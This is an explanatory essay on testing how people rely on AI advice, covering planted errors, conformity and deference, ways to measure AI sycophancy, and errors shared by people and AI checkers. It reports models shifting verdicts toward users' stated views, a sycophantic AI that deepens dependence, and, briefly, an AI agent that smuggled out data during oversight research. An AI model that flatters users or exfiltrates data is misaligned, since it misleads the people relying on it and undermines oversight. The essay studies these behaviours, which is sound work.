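Advice can strongly influence people's answers without changing their average accuracy. Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, interviewed Alex Moehring, a researcher at Purdue University and MIT, about an experiment in which over 225 radiologists used an AI tool to assess chest X-rays. The tool alone did better than about three quarters of the radiologists. Access to it moved their assessments towards the tool's but did not improve their accuracy on average. They became more accurate when the tool was confident, particularly that a patient did not have a condition, but did worse when it was uncertain than they would have with no advice.

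Moehring's two reasons are that the radiologists gave the tool's assessment too little weight and that they treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds that a patient has pneumonia and raises the probability to 60% because of a faint shadow. The AI also reports 60% because of the same shadow. She has learned nothing new and should stay at 60%. If she treats the two as separate pieces of evidence, she multiplies her odds of 1.5 to 1 by another 1.5 and arrives at 69%.

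A two-stage test can find this pattern if the assessor breaks the results down by how confident the AI was. An overall switch fraction or average weight of advice would hide it. The response tendency alone would also not explain why people resist advice. Fact-checkers in a companion experiment resisted it mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, so they would need to learn about their own mistakes. The radiologists resisted it almost entirely because they treated the AI as less accurate than it was, and they would need to learn about its track record.

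### What answering first changes

Asking people for a first answer gives the assessor a baseline, but it can also change the behavior he is trying to measure. People who have worked through the evidence may notice a mistake in the advice that they would otherwise have accepted. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) treats a required first answer as a "cognitive forcing function", a design that makes people think before they accept advice and can reduce overreliance. A trainee may therefore seem more independent in the test than she is at work, where the assistant's verdict appears as soon as she opens a claim.

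Whether people judge before or after seeing advice seems to matter most when the advice is wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in simulated cases and showed them advice from a supposed AI system either before or after they gave their own judgement. According to *Judge first, then ask*, a training page that recommends answering before consulting an AI, people who judged first were nearly twice as likely to be right when the advice was wrong. When the advice was right, people who saw it first did better.

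We would expect this if people cling to their first answers. Schoeffer and colleagues raise that risk, and add that many real decisions don't involve a separate human judgement before the AI's advice arrives. For these reasons, they studied advice that people see immediately. But people may also keep an answer because their original reasons for it still persuade them. If the trainee misread a trial once, she may well misread it the same way on a second look.

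*Judge first, then ask* bases its main claim on a study by Berger and colleagues, who compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure they call a hybrid confirmation tree. One person and the AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also works without AI advice, decides. This differs from having a person answer first and then see advice. The researchers simulated the procedure with more than 41,000 existing judgements from 1,229 people, pairing people who had judged the same cases.

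The tree was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Its accuracy was about 10 points higher when the AI was right and about 12 points lower when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. In disagreements where the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, while 34% of people accepted its advice over their own answer. In disagreements where the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, because people working alone tend to make some of the same mistakes as the AI.

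These results don't show that answering first helps the person who does it, because in at least two of the datasets, on deepfakes and predicting rearrest, the people who received ordinary advice had also answered before they saw it. The gain came from the independent second opinion, which the procedure required in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. People who were least accurate on their own gained most, about 8 points compared with 1.9 for the most accurate. If the second person was a poor judge, people did slightly worse than with ordinary advice.

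If an equally accurate colleague settled the trainee's 38 disagreements with the assistant, and the colleague's mistakes were unrelated to those of the trainee and the assistant, the expected accuracy of the service's entries would be 82.6%, compared with the 81% the trainee reaches with advice. But the assessor would still not know whether the trainee could recognise bad advice, because the trainee would never have had to respond to any.

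An assessor who worries that asking for a first answer distorts the test can give some trainees the advice at once, ask others to answer before seeing it, and give a third group no advice. If he assigns the claims and trainees at random, he can estimate how much the order matters for the group. He can see which individual answers changed only for the trainees who answered first.

### Choosing the planted errors

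A test needs enough wrong advice to measure how people respond to it, but too much wrong advice changes how they respond. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on a highly skilled AI system and too little on a less skilled one. If half the verdicts in a test are wrong and the trainee notices, the test measures how she treats an unreliable assistant. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this by setting the AI's accuracy at 80% and making its first five suggestions in each condition correct. As a result, each person saw only four wrong suggestions per condition.

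People can learn to distrust an assistant from its errors only if they notice them. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, about half of the assistant's answers were wrong, but nobody told participants which ones. Participants with the assistant were still more confident than those without it (77% versus 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of puzzles with wrong advice increased.

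In the third experiment, some participants learned after each puzzle whether they had been right, and earned money for correct answers. When they consulted the assistant, they rejected 42% of its wrong advice, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often, at 92% against 88%, so they had not just become more suspicious. Taken at face value, these rates give a d′ of about 1.2, compared with 0.3 in the control group, and c is strongly negative in both groups. Feedback and payment may have worked largely by making people think harder about the puzzles. On a single puzzle without the assistant, 64% of this group were right, compared with 42% of the control group.

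An assessor could keep the assistant's usual accuracy and test the trainee on more claims. If the assistant is wrong on 10% of claims and she is right at first on 70% of those, 100 claims will give him only seven chances to see whether she keeps a right answer despite the wrong advice. He would need about 400 claims to get 28 chances. He should also withhold feedback until the end, unless he wants to study how she learns from it.

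The AI's wrong verdicts should include both "supported" and "not supported". If they are all "supported", a trainee who is sceptical of all health claims will seem good at catching mistakes only because she is inclined to answer "not supported". *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a series of experiments with a simulated medical task, found no evidence that people's willingness to follow an AI depended on whether it made false positives or false negatives. But the participants were not medical experts, and doctors usually treat a missed disease and a false alarm very differently.

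The assessor also can't assume that people will catch an error because it is large. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people reviewed an algorithm's estimates of other people's performance, given as percentiles. They adjusted 60% of the estimates that were at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. The adjustments they made were also smaller for the larger errors. A trainee may therefore not notice a planted error that seems obvious to the assessor, who knows the answer.

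Some tasks, such as drafting a report, don't have a single first answer to record, but an assessor can still plant errors in the assistant's text. *Judge first, then ask* describes a study by Liu and colleagues (2026) that did this with 77 people and examined their logs. People who accepted the planted errors pasted text five or six times a minute, usually in whole paragraphs, while those who caught them pasted one to three times a minute and often edited what they pasted. Frequent pasting is a useful hint about where to look, but this doesn't show that it caused people to miss the errors, because they might paste quickly out of general carelessness.

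Planted errors are acceptable only where nobody will act on them. The studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed used past medical cases, so the wrong advice could not affect a patient's treatment. The health-information service could use claims it had already settled and keep the test entries out of its published database. If an assessor planted a wrong verdict in the trainee's live work and she missed it, the public could read it.

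In the ECG study, the researchers told clinicians that an AI had generated the explanations they saw, but a cardiologist had written them and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant. After such a test, the assessor should tell participants which advice was wrong, give them the right answers and explain why he misled them. Otherwise the trainee may go on believing a false claim about sports drinks that she accepted in the test. But once she knows that he plants errors, she may look for them next time, so a second test may show how carefully she works when she suspects an error.

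## Telling persuasion from conformity, by the person or by the AI

A two-stage test can show that a trainee changed her answer after seeing the assistant's verdict, but not why. The assistant's reasons may have persuaded her, she may have trusted it without weighing them, or she may not have wanted to stand out. Psychologists were trying to separate these explanations long before people took advice from AI systems.

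In 1951 Solomon Asch asked volunteers which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each volunteer sat among seven to nine people who were secretly working for Asch and who, in most of the 18 rounds, all gave the same wrong answer aloud. Volunteers went along with the wrong answer 37% of the time on average, according to Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*. The lines were easy to judge, since a control group of 37 people who wrote their answers down erred less than 0.7% of the time, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recounts that three opponents were enough to produce the full effect, but that it weakened when Asch gave the volunteer a single ally.

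*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) traces such behaviour to two motives that Deutsch and Gerard distinguished in 1955. *Normative influence* comes from wanting a group's acceptance and fearing its rejection, while *informational influence* comes from thinking the group is more likely to be right. Psychologists often call both results conformity, but informational influence leads to deference as defined earlier.

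People can also say things they don't believe. A volunteer who names the wrong line aloud but writes down the right one has complied with the group without believing its answer. An assessor who hears only the spoken answer would count it as agreement.

### Four changes to the test

To find out why a trainee accepts advice, an assessor can change one thing about it at a time.

The assessor can put different source labels on the same reasons. Some trainees read that an explanation came from an AI, others that it came from an expert or a stranger, and others see no label. Because the wording is identical, any difference between the groups comes from the label. That difference could reflect deference, if people follow an expert because experts are usually right, or conformity, if they do so because contradicting one is awkward. *LLMs Trust Their Own* describes a 1990 version of Asch's experiment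 in which public conformity was 58% when the majority belonged to the volunteer's own group and 8% when it didn't. Outsiders can presumably see lines just as well, so most of that difference was probably about belonging. The assessor should use reasons that trainees can check against the trial, because it makes sense to care who gave a reason when it depends on a fact they can't check.

He can give a verdict with no reasons, with empty reasons or with real ones. An empty reason has the length and tone of an explanation but no content, such as "a careful review of the design and results shows that the claim is supported". Suppose trainees who first disagreed adopt a bare verdict 30% of the time, one with empty reasons 45% of the time and one with real reasons 50% of the time. Of the 20 points that real reasons add, 15 come from any text that looks like a reason. Steyvers and colleagues (2025)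 found something similar in a study of 301 people, where longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones (reported in Koch, 2026, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*).

An evaluator can compare private answers with observed ones. If a trainee agrees with the assistant when her supervisor is watching but not when she answers privately, she was conforming. This works only if she believes the promise of privacy, and she may not if she has to log in under her own name.

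Finally, the assessor can *ask again later, without the advice in view*. An answer she gave only to fit in should disappear. If she keeps it, she may only be remembering the assistant's answer, so he should ask her to defend it. Before asking again, he could also tell her that the assistant has turned out to be unreliable. That would give her a reason to drop an answer she had taken on trust, but not one whose reasons she had checked for herself.

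| Change to the test | If reasons persuaded her | If she defers | If she conforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another label on the same reasons | Little change | She follows sources she thinks reliable | She follows sources she wants to please or belong with |
| Empty reasons instead of real ones | She accepts the answer less often | Little change | Little change |
| A private answer | No change | No change | She returns to her own answer |
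| The same question later, without the advice | She keeps the answer and can defend it | She keeps it while she remembers the verdict and trusts the source | She returns to her own answer |

Bad reasons can persuade people too, so a trainee who fits the persuasion column may still be a poor judge. The assessor also needs to plant errors and give plausible reasons for them.

### AI advice with and without an audience

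Venerina and colleagues combined two of these changes. They gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without any influence. In a second group, each person joined a video call with six others who were secretly following a script, and answered after four of them. The other two groups heard recordings in a robotic voice, presented as an AI system. One group heard only verdicts, while the other heard verdicts with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what most people consider right. Everyone outside the control group answered aloud and then filled in an individual form.

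On the video call, 56% of people's spoken answers differed from their written ones. With the AI, only 2.6% differed when it gave reasons and 0.8% when it didn't. One participant said, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." People apparently told the group things they didn't believe, but felt little need to appease the AI.

It is less clear how much each source changed people's minds. Venerina and colleagues report that the AI had more influence when it gave reasons than when it didn't, and that with reasons its influence did not differ significantly from the human majority's. But they describe their index as the distance from the control group's answers, and treat a smaller distance as more conformity. The control group heard no advice, so a smaller distance should mean less conformity, which would reverse the ranking. The interviews fit the researchers' reading better, since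 people who heard the AI's verdicts without reasons tended to dismiss it as undertrained.

The researchers also conclude that people who heard the AI's reasons really changed their moral judgements. The match between spoken and written answers is evidence against conformity, but these people may still have been deferring to the AI. One of them agreed that the AI knew more about morality than they did. A group that heard empty reasons would have helped to show whether people were deferring.

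### Several AIs that agree

Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether groups of AIs exert the kind of pressure to conform that Asch studied. They had 348 people in Japan each make 50 predictions about other people's income, reoffending or interest in a second date. After each prediction, participants saw the answers and explanations of one, three or five AIs, each of which was right 70% of the time, and then answered again. The number of AIs did not significantly affect how often people switched to the majority's answer, but whether the AIs agreed with each other had a large effect, as these switching rates for panels of five show.

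| Prediction | All five agree | Four agree | Three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

This looks like Asch's result, in which one ally weakened the majority's influence, although for income the difference between five and four was not significant. But it can be sensible to give more weight to a unanimous panel. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they are right 93% of the time when they all agree, but a two-to-one majority is right only 70% of the time. The AIs in the experiment had learned from the same data, so their agreement was weaker evidence than in this example, but people could still reasonably treat it as a sign of accuracy. When the panel was wrong, doing so led people to give up more of their right answers. On income, they kept 60% of their right first answers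 when two of three AIs opposed them, and 21% when all three did.

Tsuchiya and Baba think people were partly counting votes and partly giving in to social pressure, but the evidence for pressure is weak. In the main experiment, participants' average ratings of the pressure they felt ranged from 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. These ratings correlated with switching in only one of nine groups. If pressure and switching were unrelated, nine tests would still produce at least one such result about 37% of the time. Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone also didn't significantly change how often people switched.

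Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people conform to machines. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one robot version of Asch's experiment in which people did not conform, another in which they did, and a third in which children conformed while adults tended to resist. Tsuchiya and Baba also cite a study of social issues in which people did not treat agreement among AIs as a sign of reliability. Participants in their own study did, perhaps because the questions they were asked had right answers.

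### AI labels and borrowed confidence

The findings on AI labels conflict as well. Klingbeil, Gruetzner and Schreck (2024), whose work Koch summarises, found that merely knowing advice came from an AI could make people rely on it too much in risky decisions, even against their own interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied AI replies that took people's side in personal conflicts. The Decoder reported that neither telling people a reply came from an AI nor giving it a machine-like tone changed its effect. Labels may matter less when the advice is what people want to hear, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

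An AI can also change how sure people are of their own judgement. In a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues (2025), people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed. According to Koch, those who had worked with a confident AI remained more confident after it was gone, and immediate feedback on their decisions reduced this effect but did not remove it. Koch gives no effect sizes, and Tsuchiya and Baba give them only for confidence while people could see the advice. On the income task with three AIs, confidence rose from 3.90 to 4.41 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the AIs were unanimous, and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 when they disagreed.

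An assessor can test whether trainees borrow confidence from the assistant by randomly varying how sure it sounds while keeping its verdicts the same. The assessor then has the trainees judge new claims without the assistant. If those who worked with the confident version are more confident but no more accurate, their extra confidence is unjustified. They can't be deferring to the assistant's verdicts on the new claims, because it hasn't given any.

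### When the AI moves towards the person

A sycophantic AI agrees with users by shifting towards their stated views. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, point out that calling an answer sycophantic is a causal claim, because it implies that the same model would have answered differently if the user had expressed a different view. A transcript of the AI agreeing with someone can't establish that.

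To test it, the assessor puts each question to the assistant in three fresh sessions, so nothing carries over from earlier conversations. He leaves out the trainee's view in one session, states it in another and states the opposite in the third. He adds no evidence or argument in any of them.

Suppose the trainee has given first answers to the 100 claims in the two-stage test, and the assistant gives way in half the cases where it disagrees with a view the user states.

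| | View absent | View stated | View reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that match the trainee's real view | 62 | 81 | 31 |
| Verdicts that are right | 80 | 75 | 55 |

Stating her view changes 19 of the assistant's verdicts and raises her agreement rate with it from 62% to 81%, although she has learned nothing and has not changed her mind. Stating the opposite view changes 31 verdicts.

The assessor should also run the version without her view twice, because models can give different answers to the same question. If 5 verdicts differ between two identical runs, he can't attribute all 19 changes to her opinion. The reversed version tests whether mentioning any opinion makes the assistant answer "supported" more often, whichever way the opinion points, which would not be sycophancy.

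Bhalla and Gligorić's score compares the stated and reversed versions and needs no reference answers. It is

S = log₁₀ [P(answer | user suggests it) / P(answer | user suggests the opposite)],

with a tiny constant added to both probabilities to avoid dividing by zero. A score of 0 means that the suggestion makes no difference. For the example, S is log₁₀(0.81/0.31), or 0.42.

They tested six models on questions with no agreed right answer, using 500 from each of three datasets. On moral conflicts that people had posted on Reddit, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. A score of 0.13 corresponds to giving an answer about 1.3 times as often when the user suggests it, and 0.52 to about 3.3 times as often. On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly below zero, so it tended to move away from the user's view.

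Extreme scores need careful interpretation. Mistral scored 5.97 when users firmly told it which of two texts to prefer. With 500 questions, a score that high is possible only if the model never chose the text when users told it not to. It chose the text about 93% of the time when they told it to, and the tiny constant accounts for the rest of the score. The score therefore doesn't show that the model was almost a million times as likely to choose a text when told to as when told not to.

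Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped some and made others worse. Having a model consider what it would answer if the user had assumed the opposite worked better and brought most scores close to zero.

### What published rates count

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that when users stated a wrong opinion, models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, and between 46.6% and 95.1% depending on the model. These figures overstate how often the opinion changed the answer, because they include wrong answers that the models would have given anyway.

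The direction of a change also matters. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, where a model abandons a right answer under pressure from the user, from progressive sycophancy, where it abandons a wrong one. Fanous and colleagues (2025), cited in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, but changes from right to wrong in only 14.7%. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses separate rates for the different kinds of change, and compares answers to the question alone with answers to the question preceded by a correct or incorrect opinion.

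A stricter count can still depend on how many wrong opinions the assessor tries. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) includes only questions that a model answers correctly even when the answer options swap places, and counts the model as sycophantic on a question if at least one wrong opinion changes its answer. If each of three wrong opinions had an independent 10% chance of changing the answer, the rate would be 27%, compared with 10% for a single opinion.

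The kind of pressure also matters. In a study by Laban and colleagues, cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, even though the question contains no opinion to agree with. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares eleven leading models and finds that their ranking under a bare challenge is almost unrelated to their ranking under an opposing opinion. Effects were also several times larger on questions where a model was close to undecided. An assessor should therefore test the model his trainees use, on the kind of claims they deal with and with opinions worded as they would word them.

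A model can reasonably shift towards a user's view, because a knowledgeable person's opinion is evidence. But a model that treated the opinion as evidence should shift further for an expert than for a beginner. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, the user's claimed expertise changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 points for any model. The shift therefore looks more like conformity than deference to expertise.

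### Counting one opinion twice

Suppose the trainee takes the assistant's agreement as a second opinion. On her own, she is right on 70% of claims. When she hides her view from the assistant, they agree on 62 claims and are right on 56 of them (90%), so agreement gives her good reason to be more confident. When she states her view, they agree on 81 claims but are right on only 63 (78%). If she still assumes that agreement means a 90% chance of being right, she is counting her own opinion twice, once as hers and once as the assistant's. If the assistant always adopted her view, its agreement would add no information, and her confidence should stay at 70%.

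In this example, the AI's disagreement is equally informative whether or not she stated her view. In both cases, she is right on 37% of the claims where they disagree.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports an experiment on how this kind of feedback affects confidence. The 557 participants tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three were even. Over three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence and received another example from a chatbot. With an unmodified GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the chatbot instead gave random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. More people in the random group (16%) gave no final confidence rating, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

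The effect also extends to how people judge their own conduct. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In an experiment described in the 2025 preprint of the same paper, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and they trusted the AI more. The experiment had no group without an AI, so part of the difference may come from the non-sycophantic AI talking people out of their view.

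The trainee can avoid counting her opinion twice by asking the assistant before she says what she thinks. She also has to word the question neutrally, because a question like "this trial settles it, doesn't it?" gives her view away.

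## Finding errors that people and AI systems share

In the two-stage test, the trainee and the assistant were both wrong on 6 of the 100 claims before either had seen the other's answer. Neither could have influenced the other on those claims that day, but something else may have led both to the same mistake, so their judgements weren't necessarily independent.

A trainee and an AI assistant may make the same error because they learned from the same sources. If a popular website misreports a trial, the assistant's developers may have trained it on that page, and the trainee may have read it as a student. Both may also be misled by the same feature of a paper, such as an abstract that opens with the improvement when the participants' athletic background appears only in a table near the end. Or the trainee may have got her belief from an AI in the first place. Perhaps she asked a chatbot about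 sports drinks last year and remembers what it concluded but not where she learned it. The answer she gives without consulting the assistant would then still repeat AI output.

A trainee who learned something false needs a better source, and one who trusts abstracts needs practice reading the rest of the paper. Earlier AI use is harder to detect because people often forget where they learned something. An assessor could randomly assign trainees to study a new topic with or without the assistant, then check whether those who used it make more of its mistakes in later blind tests.

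Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, give examples of features that mislead both people and language models. They tested 142 people and 46 models on short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. Both groups correctly answered that soup on a stove gets warmer when someone turns on the stove. When the soup was on the table, both often got it wrong, although the soup would keep cooling even with the stove on. Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because a separate group of 70 people tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same questions again.

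Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly gemma-4-12b favoured the right answer. But this was the model whose results matched people's most closely, and the correlation shows only that the same kinds of question were hard for both. The match was weaker on individual questions. Two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, got 90% and 87% right, compared with 71% for people, and their answers were less similar to people's.

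### Reference answers from a separate route

To find shared errors, the assessor needs reference answers based on evidence that neither the trainee nor the assistant used. If both worked from the trial's abstract, he could get the full participant data or ask the researchers who ran the trial. A senior reviewer or another AI system that reads the same abstract might make the same mistake and put it in the answer key. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,957 questions to compare human and AI judgement. They required reference answers that were at least 90% accurate and came from experts or curated keys, and they rejected several datasets whose answers came from an AI judge that no human had validated.

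Even a good answer key can distort the count of shared errors. Suppose every claim is either "supported" or "not supported", and the key is wrong on a random 5% of claims. The trainee and the assistant are both right on 56 claims, but scoring with this key would count about 2.8 of these as shared errors. It would also count about 5.7 of the 6 real shared errors. About a third of the apparent shared errors would then be mistakes in the key.

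The assessor should therefore recheck every claim on which the people and the AI system both seem to be wrong, along with a random sample of the others. Shi and colleagues found a case in which people seemed to have followed a model into wrongly calling an AI agent's behaviour suspicious. When the researchers read the transcript, they saw that the agent had indeed smuggled out data. The reference answer seemed to record whether the sabotage had succeeded rather than whether the behaviour was suspicious.

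Next, he collects blind answers from the assistant and from the trainee, who works without any AI. He reads the claims that both got wrong and looks for what those claims have in common. Since people can find a pattern in almost any six claims, he should test his guess on new ones. If he suspects that abstracts cause the errors, he can move the description of the participants to the first sentence and see whether the trainee and the assistant now answer correctly.

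### How far the errors overlap

The trainee is wrong on 30% of claims and the assistant on 20%. If their errors are unrelated, we expect both to be wrong on 6% of claims (0.3 × 0.2). The table compares this with a case in which each is wrong just as often but their errors overlap more.

| | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 64 |
| Only the assistant right | 24 | 16 |
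| Only the trainee right | 14 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 14 |
| Agreement rate | 62% | 78% |
| Share of matching answers that are right | 90% | 82% |
| Error correlation (φ) | 0 | 0.44 |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.42 |

The overlap raises the agreement rate by 16 points, although neither has influenced the other or become more accurate. It also makes their agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right.

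The *error correlation*, φ (phi), is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two lists of ones and zeros, where a one marks an error. If b is the share of claims that both get wrong, and e₁ and e₂ are the error rates of the person and the AI,

φ = (b − e₁e₂) / √[e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)].

Here φ is (0.14 − 0.06)/0.183, or 0.44. A value of zero means the errors overlap only as much as they would by chance. The highest possible value is 1 if the trainee and the assistant have the same error rate, but lower if they don't. Even if the trainee made all of the assistant's mistakes, φ would be only 0.76, because she also makes others.

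*Error consistency* is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each answer is right or wrong. People and the AI system are both right or both wrong on 78% of claims, compared with 62% expected by chance, so their error consistency is (0.78 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or 0.42.

Both measures need questions of moderate difficulty. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and vision models misidentify distorted photographs. It warns that clear images reveal little because errors are rare. On the most distorted images, people were mostly guessing, and their errors overlapped little even with each other's. The paper therefore compares the overlap between models and people with the overlap between people. By that standard, an error consistency of 0.42 between a trainee and the assistant is high if two trainees have a value of 0.5 with each other, but modest if they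 have 0.9.

### Whether they choose the same wrong answer

Two students who both miss a question may have misunderstood it in different ways, but if they choose the same wrong answer, a common cause is more likely. Yes-or-no questions can't show this difference because they have only one wrong answer, so two people who are both wrong always match. A question with four options has three wrong answers, so two people who are both wrong would match a third of the time if they picked among these at random.

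But people and AI systems rarely pick at random. Suppose the assessor uses claims for which the right verdict is "insufficient evidence", and the other options are "supported", "partly supported" and "refuted". The trainee and the assistant are both wrong on 60 claims and choose the same wrong verdict on 36 of them (60%), far more than the third expected if they chose among the wrong verdicts at random. But if each chose "supported" on 42 of the 60 claims and split the rest evenly between the other two, they would often match merely because both lean towards "supported".

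A *shuffled baseline* corrects for this. The assessor keeps the assistant's 60 wrong verdicts in order, shuffles the trainee's verdicts among the same claims and counts the matches. He repeats this thousands of times. Each shuffle preserves how often the assistant and the trainee each chose each verdict but breaks any link to particular claims. The shuffles average about 32 matches, and roughly one in ten produces 36 or more. The 36 matches in the original verdicts are therefore weak evidence that the same claims misled both in the same way.

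He should also randomise the order of the options separately for the trainee and the assistant. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that models' apparent certainty on multiple-choice questions came partly from an option's position in the list. If the trainee and the assistant both favour the third option, they will make matching mistakes for a reason unrelated to the subject.

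### People and models, compared with two models

Shi and colleagues measured these overlaps on AI oversight questions, such as whether a chatbot was being deceptive, whether an agent's plan was unsafe, or what the answer to a factual question was. They took the most common answer among three people as the human answer. On the questions held back for testing, human errors correlated with a model's at 0.41, while the errors of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, correlated with each other at 0.60.

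People and Sonnet were about equally accurate across the full set, at 62.5% and 65.3%. Only people were right on 12.7% of all questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Both were therefore wrong on 22%, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. The correlations don't show why the errors overlap. The researchers combined eight datasets, and if some are hard for everyone, that alone will raise the correlations.

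The gap between people and models was wider in a study of fake legal evidence. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) had 136 people and four AI models judge whether images of things like damaged goods and receipts were real or AI-generated. Across images, people's accuracy correlated only weakly with each model's (0.26 to 0.34), while the models' accuracy correlated strongly with each other's (0.66 to 0.84). One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way, but all four models judged it real, citing features such as natural lighting and texture.

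These correlations probably exaggerate how differently people and models judge the images. All four models were heavily biased towards answering "real". They never called a real photograph fake, and they missed more than half of the fakes. This shared bias makes their errors correlate even if they rely on different features of the images. The human figures are also noisy, because fewer than two people on average judged each fake in the comparison, and this noise lowers the correlations that involve them.

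Tan and colleagues also report that all four models missed the same 38.8% of fakes, compared with the 9.9% expected if their errors were independent. Most of that gap arises because some image generators produce fakes that are hard for every model to detect. If we multiply the four models' miss rates separately for each of the six generators and then average the results, we would expect all four to miss about 29%. A court that relied on four models to catch a fake would still be at risk, because the forger can choose the generator.

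*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choices. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13%. These baselines assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, so the excess may look larger than it would against a shuffled baseline. Ding used a baseline that preserved each model's overall preferences, and GPT and Claude models still chose the same wrong answers more often than it predicted in the smaller two of the three pairs he compared. He calls the analysis exploratory.

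Models from the same company made more similar mistakes in Kim and colleagues' data, but so did accurate models from different companies. A more accurate model, or one from a competitor, may therefore not make very different errors.

### Using a second AI as a check

Suppose the health-information service has a checker test the assistant's verdicts on 100 claims by judging each claim without seeing the assistant's verdict. The assistant is wrong on 20 claims. Each possible checker is also wrong on 20, so the checkers differ only in how many of their errors the assistant shares. The correlations for the person and the second AI come from Shi and colleagues.

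| Checker | Error correlation with the assistant | Assistant's errors the checker repeats | Assistant's errors the checker exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to the assistant's | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Person | 0.41 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| Second AI | 0.60 | 13.6 | 6.4 |

The second AI lets through about two thirds of the assistant's mistakes, and the service would see the two systems agree on each one. In practice, a second AI might still be a better checker than a person if it were much more accurate. The service should test both on its own claims before choosing.

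Asking the same AI repeatedly is an even weaker check. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered each of a set of difficult science questions 50 times. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. An assessor also shouldn't use one AI's answers as the key for marking another's. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

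When the checker and the assistant disagree, somebody still has to decide who is right. In Shi and colleagues' data, a person paired with a model would have reached 78% to 79% accuracy if the right answer had always been chosen when either had it. Two models would have reached about 75%. The researchers tried to get close to this accuracy by using confidence measures to choose between the person's answer and the model's. Across 260 combinations of dataset, pairing and confidence measure, even the method that did best on the test questions was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better source alone.

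The person also has to answer before seeing the AI's work. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided people were right 36.7% of the time, while people who had seen a list of possible answers from Sonnet were right 20.6% of the time. On questions that Gemini got wrong, people were right 36.2% of the time without its help and 21.8% with it. The researchers recorded no random assignment to these conditions, so the help may not explain the whole drop in either case.

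### Many users of one AI

If a hundred trainees all say that a claim is supported, their agreement can be strong evidence that they are right. The mathematical basis for this is the *Condorcet jury theorem*. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) states it for an odd number of people who choose between two answers. If they judge independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows. For example, if each person is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and more than 99.9% of the time in a group of 101.

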